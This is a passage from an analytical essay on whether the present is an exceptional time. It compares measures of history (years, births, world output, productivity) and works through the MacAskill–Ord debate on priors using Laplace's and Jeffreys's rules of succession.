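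Nₙ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ).

If the number of competitors stays constant, the chance of a new record is 1/n, so records become rarer. If the number multiplies by a factor a each time, the chance settles at 1 − 1/a. For activity that grows at 3 per cent a year, a is about 3.3 over 40 years, so the chance is again about 70 per cent.

Krug also notes that whether one period sets a record is independent of whether any other does. Each period can hold the record at its own close, even though two can't hold it at once. Suppose activity grows at 2 per cent a year, multiplying by about 2.7 every fifty years. Each half-century then has a 63 per cent chance of producing the greatest advance up to its own end. If people in four successive half-centuries all believed theirs had done so, we should expect two or three of the four beliefs to be correct. The chance that all four were correct is about 16 per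 cent, and that all four were wrong, under 2 per cent.

Yang's model did not explain how often Olympic records were broken. He estimated that the number of athletes grew by a factor of only 1.08 between games, which gives a 7.4 per cent chance of a record in an event each time, but real athletes broke records much more often. Krug describes a later model by Ballerini and Resnick in which performances also improve steadily from one games to the next, and the chance of a record again settles at a constant value. For inventions, the equivalent question is whether a typical attempt today achieves more or less than one in the past. If attempts triple every 40 years but each becomes only a third as likely to reach a given standard over the same period, the two changes cancel out and counting in years works again.

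DeBoer's claim of "just as much cause" is exactly true only if growth is steady. In the history from the table, growth jumped from 0.1 to 3 per cent 200 years ago. At the moment of the jump, the previous 40 years contained 4 per cent of all events so far. The share for the most recent 40 years was 7 per cent 40 years after the jump, 19 per cent after 80 years and 39 per cent after 120 years, and it is 65 per cent now. It rose slowly because the new growth took a long time to outweigh the accumulated past. If real history was anything like this, people in the 1860s had much less reason than people today to think that the greatest advance so far had happened in their own time.

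This does not make the greatest advance so far likely to be the greatest ever. Under steady growth of 3 per cent, each successive 40-year period has a 70 per cent chance of producing an advance greater than any before it. Today's record has a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 80 years of such growth, and about a 1 in 160,000 chance of surviving 400. If activity stopped tomorrow, however, the record would be permanent.

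## Measuring the growth: people, output and productivity

Alexander estimates the share of human history that fell within deBoer's lifetime at 7 per cent measured by people, 66 per cent by world output, 20 per cent by the logarithm of output, and 35 and 15 per cent by two versions of productivity. From these he picks 15 per cent as the chance that the most exciting technical advance so far came in that lifetime. Newer figures extend the calculation to the 44 years from deBoer's birth in 1981 to 2025.

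### People

*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. About 8.2 billion people were alive in 2025, so the living make up about 7 per cent of everyone ever born.

Alexander needs a slightly different quantity. About 6 billion people were born between 1981 and 2025. If every birth is equally likely to produce the greatest playwright, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the playwright was born in deBoer's lifetime. The chance rises to about 9 per cent if we include playwrights who were alive for only some of it, because 4.5 billion people were already living in 1981. For a discovery that anyone might make on any day of their life, years of life are a better measure than births. PRB thinks life expectancy at birth averaged only about ten years for most of history, so most births added few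 years. On its population figures, about 13 per cent of all the years people have lived came after 1981.

Two figures in PRB's table don't match its method. PRB assumes steady growth within each period, which reproduces its figures from 8000 BCE to 1200. But the same method gives 11 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, where the table has 1.1 billion, and 1.6 billion before 50,000 BCE, where the table has 7.9 billion. The two discrepancies partly cancel, and correcting both would lower the share of people ever born who are alive now only from 7.0 to 6.8 per cent. The population in the year 1 matters more. PRB uses 300 million, but other standard estimates are nearer 170 million, which would raise the share to 8.6 per cent. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that PRB's total of 117 billion births is far too small, but even doubling it would only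 halve the share.

### Output

The World Bank puts world output in 2025 at 180 trillion dollars, in 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in living costs. Output grew by 3.4 per cent that year, the same as its average since 2000. The Bank's comparable figures start in 1990, so *Global GDP over the long run*, from Our World in Data, extends them backwards using growth rates from older sources. Doing the same with growth rates from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) gives about 45 trillion dollars for 1981. Output has therefore quadrupled in deBoer's lifetime, and 75 per cent of today's yearly output has been added since he was born. Alexander's 66 per cent came from a rise from 40 to 120 trillion.

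Both percentages measure the rise in *yearly* output. The rule of accumulated activity uses all the output people have ever produced, since work in any year could have led to the invention. De Long's estimates and the later figures, added up, imply that about 66 per cent of everything produced since 10,000 BCE dates from after 1981, or 62 per cent of everything since 300,000 BCE. The match with Alexander's figure is a coincidence, because the two methods agree exactly only when growth has always been exponential at the same rate. Actual growth was much slower for most of history, which left a larger accumulated past than constant growth at the recent rate would have.

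### The logarithm of output

Alexander prefers the logarithm of output for inventions because equal proportional gains then count equally. The logarithm also suits a world where ideas get harder to find.

The share of log growth that falls in the last D years of a history of T years is

(D/T) × (g/ḡ),

where g is the average growth rate over those D years and ḡ is the average over the whole history. If growth has always been steady, g/ḡ is 1 and the share is simply D/T, the same as on deBoer's clock of years.

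The present stands out on this measure only because growth has sped up. Output has grown by an average of 0.09 per cent a year since 10,000 BCE and by 3.15 per cent a year since 1981, which is 34 times faster. The last 44 years are 0.37 per cent of that period, so they account for 34 times that share of the log growth, or 12.6 per cent. If the count starts in 1950, the speed-up disappears. DeBoer's lifetime is then 59 per cent of the years but only 51 per cent of the log growth, because output grew faster between 1950 and 1981 than it has since. Output rose more than fivefold in the 44 years before his birth and fourfold in the 44 years after it.

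The answer depends heavily on where one starts counting:

| Start of the count | Yearly output then (billions of 1990 dollars) | Share of log growth since 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.04 | 10% |
| 300,000 BCE | 0.34 | 11% |
| 10,000 BCE | 1.4 | 13% |
| Year 1 | 69 | 20% |
| 1500 | 218 | 23% |
| 1750 | 477 | 27% |
| 1900 | 2,052 | 37% |

Alexander doesn't give the starting point for his 20 per cent, but we can calculate it. A tripling of output is 20 per cent of the log growth if output grew about 240-fold in total, so the starting output was 120 trillion dollars a year divided by 240, or half a trillion. On De Long's estimates, the world economy reached that size in the sixteenth or seventeenth century. If Alexander had started at the birth of farming, the tripling would have been about 10 per cent of the log growth. The newer figures give 13 per cent because output quadruples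 in them.

There is no obviously correct starting point. It should be the time when the event first became possible, which is quite recent for an invention that needs electricity and very early for the greatest invention of any kind.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Nobody recorded world output in 10,000 BCE, so De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. He inferred the incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, an extra $1,165 of average income went with population growth one percentage point faster. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times, so slow population growth implied low incomes. In the paper's 2014 reprint, he writes that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". Skeletons provide some independent support for the low incomes. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63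 inches in height, compared with 69 today, which suggests that they were very poor.

So the estimates depend mostly on population figures, which are also poor. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six datasets and found that few, if any, were independent. Many authors take at least some of their numbers from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The atlas relies on work from decades earlier, and its figure for the time before farming is based partly on how densely gorillas live today. De Long noted that agreement between population estimates doesn't show that they are correct, "just that they are the same".

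In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced the sources of a widely used population series by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long took his population figures from Kremer.

These faults have surprisingly little effect on the log shares. Log growth depends only on the first and last values, so errors about Rome or medieval China do not affect a count that starts in 10,000 BCE. If De Long's figure for 10,000 BCE is ten times too high or too low, the share since 1981 changes from 13 per cent to 10 or 16 per cent, respectively.

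De Long's treatment of new goods doesn't matter much here either. He says he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could buy only things that existed before 1800, yet standard statistics would show no loss. Since about three-quarters of world spending now goes on things that didn't exist then, he multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. The figures above leave this factor out. Including it raises the log share since 10,000 BCE only from 12.6 to about 13.4 per cent, because he spreads the adjustment evenly over the years.

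Poor data is a bigger problem for claims about how growth sped up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, wrote that growth seems to have been faster from the year 1 to 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could undo this apparent speed-up. PRB's and Kremer's estimates for that year differ by more than that.

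### Productivity

More people working longer hours with more machines will produce more, even if nobody invents anything. Economists therefore calculate total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. It tracks technical progress more closely than output does, but it is harder to measure, and no series goes back to the first farmers.

Alexander estimated his figures of 35 per cent for productivity and 15 per cent for its logarithm by eye from a graph. Together they imply that productivity rose about 1.5-fold in deBoer's lifetime and about 14-fold over the whole series. Productivity growth in his lifetime was therefore about 0.9 per cent a year, well below the growth of output, which also reflects a larger workforce and more capital. World output per person has risen 2.2-fold since 1981. It grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025, slightly above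 its average since 2000.

The usual reason for taking logarithms is that productivity grows exponentially, but this may be false. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) finds that across countries and periods productivity grows linearly, by roughly the same amount each year. If he is right, the absolute measure gives every year equal weight, and the logarithm gives recent years too little. Suppose productivity rises in a straight line from 1 to 5 over 200 years. The last 40 years contain 20 per cent of the absolute gain, which matches their share of the time, but only 11 per cent of the log gain.

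In Philippon's model, the yearly gain is constant within each period but differs between periods, so the present could still stand out if its yearly gain is unusually large. But a falling percentage growth rate isn't evidence in the model that anything has gone wrong. In the example, growth falls from 2 per cent a year to 0.4 even though the yearly gain never changes.

### Did progress slow down after 1970?

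DeBoer thinks it "inarguable" that technological growth has slowed dramatically compared with the century from 1870 to 1970. He takes his evidence from the economist Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which separates that century from the years since. He likes the book because Gordon explains why each sector of the American economy slowed.

On De Long's estimates, the world economy has grown faster since 1970 than it did from 1875 to 1970. Output per person grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the earlier period and has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year since. Total output grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the earlier period and has grown by 3.2 per cent a year since. Growth since 1970 has been slower only than in the exceptional boom of 1950 to 1970, when total output grew by almost 5 per cent a year.

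This doesn't refute Gordon, who writes about the United States. Much of the world's growth since 1970 came from China and other poorer countries adopting things that richer ones already had. That matters enormously to the people there, but a factory in Guangdong that installs a forty-year-old process hasn't invented anything. Productivity in the leading countries is probably the better guide for forecasting the next great invention, and deBoer has a stronger case on that measure.

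DeBoer's own examples look different in proportional terms. About 15 per cent of American babies died in their first year in the 1910s, 2.6 per cent in 1960 and 0.6 per cent in 2010. He calls the second improvement very small compared with the first, and in lives saved per thousand births it is. But mortality fell by a factor of 5.8 in the first period and 4.3 in the second. He also mentions "ceiling effects", which apply to much of his list. Once nearly every home has a flush toilet, the share of homes with one can barely rise, however much progress there is elsewhere.

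The slowdown is much clearer against a trend of *accelerating* growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate used to rise with the size of the economy, but that growth has fallen far behind this pattern over the last half-century. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, David Roodman estimates that since 10,000 BCE the growth rate has risen roughly as output to the power 0.55. The economy is six times larger than in 1970, so by that estimate it should be growing about 2.7 times as fast as it was then, but growth has dropped from nearly 5 per cent to a little over 3.

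The effect of a slowdown on the forecast depends on the measure. The next table gives the share of the total from 10,000 BCE to 2069 that would fall in the 44 years *after* 2025.

| Measure | Growth stays at 3.15% | Growth halves | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output ever produced | 73% | 64% | 55% |
| Rise in yearly output | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Logarithm of output | 11% | 6% | 0% |

A slowdown in output does not directly affect the share of births, which depends on fertility. Productivity follows the same pattern as the last two rows, because both of Alexander's versions measure its rise. DeBoer's argument therefore works best against people who use logs, as Alexander does.

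### Two past cases and the 30 per cent

Alexander's 30 per cent for a change in growth as large as farming or industry is his 15 per cent counted twice, once for each past case. Strictly, 0.3 is the expected number of changes. If they arrive independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.3) = 26 per cent.

He checks this against history by noting that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago, about what one would expect at 30 per cent a lifetime.

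The check uses only the latest gap. Farming began more than a hundred lifetimes before industry, and a gap that long would be extremely unlikely at a constant rate of 30 per cent per lifetime. Alexander isn't committed to a constant rate, since he thinks earlier lifetimes contained less progress, but if the rate varies, the latest gap alone can't confirm the 30 per cent figure.

A more serious problem is that Alexander's 15 per cent leaves out the period when farming, one of his two cases, began. As a share of log output, it implies a count that starts in the first millennium BCE, thousands of years too late to include farming. Starting in 300,000 BCE instead gives deBoer's lifetime 11 per cent of log output, so the expected number of changes is 0.22 and the probability is 20 per cent. This is lower than Alexander's figure, but not by enough to help deBoer much.

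The estimate also assumes that the next few decades will bring as much progress as the last few, that a third change is possible, and that log progress is the right clock. The two cases are a small test of the last assumption, because events should be scattered fairly evenly along a good clock.

| Clock | Farming (10,000 BCE) | Industry (1750) | Share since 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 300,000 BCE | 96% of the way | 99.9% | 0.015% |
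| Births | 8% | 83% | 5% |
| Logarithm of output since 300,000 BCE | 11% | 58% | 11% |
| All output since 300,000 BCE | 6% | 17% | 62% |

Both changes fall in the last 4 per cent of history on the clock of years, which would happen by chance about once in 630 times. They fall in the first 17 per cent on the clock of accumulated output, which has a chance of about 1 in 36. Their positions on the clocks of births and log output are not unusual. The two cases therefore count against the clock of years, which deBoer uses, and less strongly against accumulated output, which makes the present look most special. The births clock gives a 10 per cent chance of a change in a period like the last 44 years, compared with 20 per cent for log output. Two cases can't settle much, though, and farming's position on the log output clock depends on guesses about Stone Age output.

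### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson's model of history as a few eras of exponential growth also measures time by the logarithm of output, counting how many times output doubled in each era. In his preferred version, hunting lasted about 9 doublings and farming about 7.6, although hunting took around two million years and farming only a few thousand. Industry had lasted more than 9 doublings by 2000, and the economy has doubled once more since.

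If eras last for a similar number of doublings, the next one is overdue, and a change is more likely than the constant rate suggests. Hanson's calculation put the next change in 1976 or 1996, but it didn't happen in either year. He got 2067 and 2075 by counting doublings differently, and 2072 by using the growth of animal brains as the precedent. The missed early dates suggest that one can learn little from two intervals.

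Hanson also tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output actually rose 37-fold. The four-mode version predicted a 35-fold rise, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. He concluded that the models forecast growth rates better than dates.

Even the dates of past changes are uncertain. The preferred version lets industry and farming overlap for a long time, so industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020, whereas the four-mode version dates this to 1903. If the 2020 date is right, a change as large as the one Alexander asks about has already happened in deBoer's lifetime, and most people didn't notice.

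Garfinkel doubts that we can learn much about earlier growth. He is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. In his reply, Christiano prefers continuous acceleration with a lot of noise. He argues that three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit the data after 1500 badly, and that people take them seriously mainly because of a folk belief that farming and industry began suddenly. Roodman is open to sudden changes and gives real weight to the possibility that they are all behind us.

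This disagreement affects Alexander's estimate, which depends on the number of past changes in growth. With 11 per cent of log output in the lifetime, one past change gives a probability of 11 per cent, two give 20 and three give 28. If growth accelerated smoothly, there are no separate changes to count, and he would have to forecast the growth rate instead.

### Choosing milestones in hindsight

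Listing the great inventions by date would supply more cases, but the list would probably favour recent ones, because a modern author knows far more about the last century than about the Bronze Age. A new kind of plough may have mattered more to people in 3000 BCE than the home computer did to people in 1980, but nobody wrote down who invented it. DeBoer complains, with some justification, about charts of progress on which the step from the Apple Macintosh to the hybrid car looks bigger than the step from the telescope to the telephone.

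Hindsight can also make the past look better than the present. We have had at least fifty years to see the value of the inventions of 1870 to 1970, and we have forgotten the failures. In 1890, fourteen years after its invention, the telephone was still a curiosity to most people. DeBoer compares the fifteen years from Sputnik to Apollo 17 with the fifteen from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14, which sets the most famous achievement of one period against the yearly upgrades of a single product in another. The later period also includes DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which he considers very promising for finding drugs.

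## Choosing a prior when the future has no known end

Alexander had two past cases to count, farming and industry. Human extinction and value lock-in have no past cases, and nobody knows how many centuries remain, so any estimate for them depends almost entirely on the prior. MacAskill and Ord argued about that prior in 2019, in the comments on the early version of MacAskill's essay. MacAskill's prior for the present century was one in a million, and Ord's was one in 20. They were partly asking about different events, but they also disagreed about the shape of the prior and how to measure time.

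### MacAskill's million centuries

MacAskill set the end of time at a trillion years from now, when the last stars will have formed, and gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting that long. That chance alone adds 100 million years, or a million centuries, to the expected length of the future. He gave each of those centuries an equal chance of being the most influential, so the present century's chance was 1 in a million. He thought this somewhat too low, because people in later centuries have less future left to influence. Dividing the probability evenly among only the first tenth of the centuries raises the present one's chance to 1 in 100,000.

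The calculation treats an average length as if it were the actual one. A commenter pointed out that a trillion years contain ten billion centuries. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential, the chances would add up to 10,000 instead of 1. In March 2020 MacAskill restated the prior: *if* civilisation lasts n centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/n. To remove the "if", one has to average 1/n over all the possible lengths,

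P(1)/1 + P(2)/2 + P(3)/3 + …,

where P(n) is the chance of lasting exactly n centuries, counting from now.

In the commenter's example, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent in every century. The expected future is then 100 centuries, so MacAskill's first method gives this century a 1 per cent chance of being the most influential one left. Averaging 1/n over the possible futures, where n is the number of centuries in each, gives 4.65 per cent, mostly from short futures. This average can never be less than the chance that this century is the last, because a last century is automatically the most influential one left. MacAskill agreed that he had averaged the wrong way. But he thought longtermists should care mainly about worlds with an enormous future, so he confined his claim to those worlds, where 1/n is tiny.

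In his later essay, MacAskill derives the prior of 1/n from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, before looking at any evidence, one should consider oneself equally likely to be anyone in a given possible history. The chance of being among the m people out of n who have the most of some quality is then m/n. For example, the chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, far fewer than he expects, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million.

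### Ord's declining prior

Ord replied that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on its prior and that an even spread was the wrong choice. If a domain stretches indefinitely in one direction, he said, probability should shrink with distance rather than be spread evenly up to an arbitrary end. An even spread over an endless future is impossible, since any fixed chance per century, however small, eventually adds up to more than 1. Ord had a further reason to use a shrinking prior for extinction and lock-in, because an early event rules out a later one. If the hazard rate is known and constant, the prior falls by the same proportion every century.

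Nobody knows the hazard rate, though, and this uncertainty slows the decline. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent a century. The chance of the event in the first century is the average of the two, about 5 per cent. If 50 centuries then pass without the event, the higher rate becomes very unlikely, because at that rate so long a wait would happen only about once in 194 times. The chance for the next century falls to 0.15 per cent, although the world is no safer. Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect*, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." He adds that the economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics for discount rates. Someone who doesn't know which constant discount rate to use should discount the distant future as if the rate fell over time.

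Laplace's rule of succession extends this reasoning from two possible rates to all possible rates. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, putting each one back, and getting only white so far. The derivation has four steps, with each century treated as a draw.

1. Let p be the unknown chance of the event in each century, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
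2. For a given p, the chance of n centuries in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 centuries without the event is 1/(n + 2).
4. Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that the next century is also quiet, given that n have been. The chance of the event in the next century is therefore **1/(n + 2)**.

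Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He thought the Earth was 5,000 years old and the Sun had therefore risen 1,826,213 times, which gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it won't rise tomorrow. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many people dismissed the rule because this figure seemed absurd. But the rule is for someone who knows nothing except the count. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) note that Laplace knew it fails when we know more than that, as we do about the Sun.

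Ord preferred a variant named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. It replaces the flat prior in step 1 with one proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to hazard rates near 0 or 1, because Ord thinks these are more likely than rates in between. Laplace's prior is equivalent to having already seen one trial with the event and one without, and Jeffreys's to having seen half a trial of each. After n real trials without the event, the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of ½/(n + 1), or **1/(2n + 2)**. This is about half of Laplace's figure, and Ord acknowledged that it made his case slightly harder.

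*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without a lock-in or any other such event. The chance for this century is therefore 1 in 2,002 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 by the Jeffreys variant. Ord rounded these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, since the extra 2 only reflects how one divides up time. But he also thought that time should be measured by the number of lives that have ended. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of history than a two-thousandth, and the chances rise to 1 in 20 and 1 in 40. A Bayes factor of about 2 would raise 1 in 20 to 10 per cent, and a factor of about 4 would do the same for 1 in 40. Starting from MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, the factor would have to be about 11,000.

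Ord also presented this use of the rule at a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, as a simple heuristic for unprecedented events.

### Equal chances for every tenfold span

Ord argued that his prior was as natural as MacAskill's because it gave every order of magnitude of time, such as centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, the same chance of containing the event. He was wrong to call these chances unconditional. Laplace's rule gives them as follows.

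| Centuries | Chance that the event first happens then | Chance if it hasn't happened before then |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 11–100 | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| 101–1,000 | 0.9% | 89.9% |

The chances are nearly equal only for someone who has already reached the start of the span. The unconditional chance for century n is 1/n − 1/(n + 1), which is close to 1/n², so each tenfold span is about a tenth as likely as the one before to contain the event. Ord gave the correct 1/n² in a later comment. Equal unconditional chances would require 1/n, and those chances add up to infinity. (The Jeffreys variant falls more slowly, roughly as 1/n to the power 1.5, and gives each tenfold span a chance of about 68 per cent if the event hasn't happened before.)

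If an event has not happened in 2,000 centuries, Laplace's rule gives an even chance that it will happen within the next 2,000 centuries and a 90 per cent chance that it will happen within the next 18,000. Gott's rule, which uses a thing's age to predict how much longer it will last, gives the same forecast.

### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill had expected to disagree with people like Ord mainly about the evidence for extinction risk and lock-in, and was surprised to find that they disagreed mainly about the prior. He accepted that there was a strong case for basing the prior on the number of people, but since each person in a populous century has a smaller share of the influence, he preferred to ask whether he was among the 100,000 most influential people ever. Even counting only the first 100 billion people, the chance of that is one in a million. He found it extraordinary that the fate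 of the universe might be settled about now, with almost nobody noticing, and a prior that made this look ordinary seemed to him like a trick.

He then applied Laplace's rule to other superlatives. Under the rule, the first human being would have had to assign a 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three has to be the most influential.

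The missing quarter is the chance that three trials pass without the event. Allowing for that chance makes no sense for a superlative, which somebody must hold, but it is correct for a lock-in, which may never happen. Ord similarly replied that he wouldn't use the rule for a superlative in a population of known size, but would use it where the number of people to come is radically uncertain, or where an early event prevents later ones. He relied on the fact that a century in which humanity died out, or locked in its values, would have a good claim to be the most influential.

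Ord then argued that if a century with extinction or lock-in would probably be the most influential, MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of either this century, even after considering the evidence. Yet MacAskill had derived that prior from a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity lasts a trillion years, which is compatible with a 50 per cent chance of extinction within a hundred years. This seems a strong objection to the prior as MacAskill first stated it, but a weaker one to the version confined to worlds with an enormous future, because humanity survives this century in all of those worlds. However, that version can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is.

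MacAskill also objected that the answer depends on where the count starts. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a lock-in this century is about 1 in 5 counting from 1750, 1 in 52 from the first cities, 1 in 2,002 from the first *Homo sapiens*, 1 in 25,000 from the first members of the genus *Homo* and 1 in 2 million from the first mammals. These are all different answers to the same question. A uniform prior also depends on the population chosen, but he thought this dependence was reasonable. The chance of being the funniest person in Scotland differs from the chance of being the funniest in Britain because these are different claims.

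One reader defended the uniform prior, which Ord had faulted for needing an arbitrary end. Laplace's rule needs an arbitrary start, so the reader saw no reason to prefer it. Another answered that a uniform prior needs both a start and an end. Ord pointed out that the start matters much less when time is measured in people rather than years, because populations were so small for so long. This holds for any start in prehistory. Only about 8 per cent of all births came before farming, so starting with farming changes his 1 in 20 chance to about 1 in 18. But 83 per cent of all births came before 1750, so starting then raises the chance to about 23 per cent.

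MacAskill was less confident about his last worry, that there are too many hypotheses. Nobody has yet locked in any set of values, so the rule gives a lock-in of any kind the same chance as a lock-in of Kantian values, fascist values or any other particular set. If each has a chance of 1 in 20, the chances of 21 incompatible sets of values add up to more than 100 per cent.

### How long would one have expected to wait?

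Ord conceded this problem and suggested first judging, before seeing any history, over what period one would give each event an even chance of happening. Laplace's rule would then only update that judgement as time passes. He thought the resulting prior would still fall off as 1/n², but he wasn't sure and supposed there might be literature on the question.

There is, and he was right. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a general form of Laplace's rule with an adjustable number, α. The chance of the event on the next trial is 1/(n + α + 1), and the chance that the first n trials all pass without it is α/(α + n). The latter is one half when n equals α, so α is the waiting period that Ord wanted. Setting α to 1 gives Laplace's original rule. With 2,000 centuries behind us, the results are:

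| Even chance expected within | Chance of 2,000 quiet centuries | Chance for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 2,002 |
| 2,000 centuries | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,001 |
| 20,000 centuries | 91% | 1 in 22,001 |
| 1 million centuries | 99.8% | about 1 in 1 million |

So Ord's repaired rule can produce MacAskill's original figure. α hardly affects the forecast when it is small compared with the history so far, but determines the forecast when it is large. A specific event, such as a lock-in of Kantian values, should have a larger α than a lock-in of any kind, which keeps the total probability below 100 per cent. The drawback is that someone has to choose α for each event by judgement. Tom Davidson later based a forecast of advanced AI on a repair of this kind.

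The middle column of the table concerns a difficulty that Ord admitted. A commenter asked how likely it was, on his prior, that the most influential century was already in the past. Ord answered that it was very likely, which was a problem for him but not for MacAskill if one thinks that century hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule, counted in centuries, gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that it would not have happened by now. Ord thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out.

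The problem is smaller with his other choices. The Jeffreys variant gives a 1 in 79 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event. If history is instead counted as 20 trials, each with as many people as are alive now, the chance is 1 in 21 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 8 by Jeffreys's. It is still odd that the result depends so much on the size of a trial. If every life counted as a trial, Laplace's rule would have made it almost certain that the event came tens of thousands of years ago.

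Another commenter objected to MacAskill's evenly spread prior because it makes it very unlikely that firsts such as farming and the Moon landing would come so early. But as someone else replied, Ord's kind of prior makes it unlikely that they would take as long as they did.

### Mixing the priors

Ord had argued that someone who couldn't decide between the two priors should mix them, and that even a modest weight on his own would keep the chance of a pivotal century substantial. One objection was that 2,000 centuries without a pivotal one are strong evidence for the other prior over his. Ord replied that he had been thinking of updating each prior on the history so far and then averaging the two forecasts. He acknowledged that averaging the priors first and then updating the mixture might be better, and that this would lessen or even eliminate the effect he had claimed.

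The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane first worked out a simple case of a mixed prior in 1932, which Wagenmakers and colleagues reconstruct. Half of the prior goes to the hypothesis that the event never happens, and half to Laplace's rule. A run of n trials without the event is certain if the event never happens, but has probability 1/(n + 1) under Laplace's rule, so the Bayes factor in favour of "never" is n + 1. The probability that the event can happen therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/(n + 2). Multiplying this by 1/(n + 2), the chance of the event on the next trial under Laplace's rule, gives an overall chance of 1/(n + 2)².

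| Way of mixing | 2,000 centuries | 20 trials by people |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule alone | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 22 |
| Update each prior, then average | 1 in 4,004 | 1 in 44 |
| Average the priors, then update | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 484 |

If the priors stand for rival hypotheses about how the world works, the bottom row is correct, because Bayes's theorem applies to those hypotheses. Ord's prior then adds almost nothing when trials are counted by centuries. When they are counted by people, it still leaves about 0.2 per cent, because 20 quiet trials are much weaker evidence against it than 2,000. The choice of clock therefore affects both what Ord's prior predicts and how strongly past evidence counts against it.

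Another proposal was to average over many simple shapes for how influence might vary through history: flat, rising, falling, or with a single peak or trough. Assuming a long future, the commenter who suggested it gave a 20 per cent chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 1 per cent chance that it would come in the next ten centuries. These rose to more than 50 per cent and 2 per cent after the commenter allowed for early people being able to affect later ones but not the reverse. The 2 per cent figure is about 0.2 per cent a century, though its close match with the mixture above is accidental, since the commenter was judging by feel and asking about influence. Ord liked the approach but didn't accept that a flat prior with an arbitrary end was especially simple. He also doubted that influence should peak at the end of history, at least when one counts in years. Nobody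 knows when the end will come, so any such peak is spread over a very long time.

Ord separated two versions of his argument. The strong version is that the prior falls as 1/n², which he called his usual default but offered mostly as an illustration. The weak version, his main point, is only that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill was sympathetic to giving early people more weight, but thought that giving every order of magnitude an equal chance went too far. Ord said that if they both accept the weak version, the prior alone can't settle whether the claim that our time is exceptional is too improbable for any evidence to support.

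The weak version has some independent support. One reader imagined waking up with no knowledge of the world and considering an event that hasn't happened yet. The chance that it comes within ten days should be the same as if one had woken a century later, because one couldn't tell the two dates apart. The only continuous distribution with this property is the exponential, which declines over time. But the argument doesn't determine the rate of decline, and a decline of one part in a million per century is hardly different from MacAskill's even spread.

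### One rule, four clocks

Ord's step from centuries to people raised his estimate a hundredfold. Carrying the same rule on to output tests whether it can be trusted. For this it helps to have a form that doesn't depend on the size of a trial. By Laplace's rule, as Wagenmakers and colleagues note, the chance that z further trials all pass without the event is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). If the trials are very small, the 1s no longer matter. The chance that the event comes during the next stretch of history is then

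k/(N + k),

where N is the amount on the clock so far and k is the amount the stretch will add. The corresponding Jeffreys figure is 1 − √(N/(N + k)).

The table applies both of them to the next hundred years, assuming output grows at 3 per cent a year and so multiplies about twentyfold. The figures for past output are derived from De Long's estimates and counted from the beginning of farming.

| Clock | So far (N) | Next century (k) | Laplace | Jeffreys |
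|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2,000 centuries | 1 century | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| People, using Ord's twentieth | 20 parts | 1 part | 5% | 2.4% |
| Logarithm of output | 11 units | 3 units | 21% | 11% |
| All output ever produced | 36 years of today's output | 636 years of today's output | 95% | 77% |

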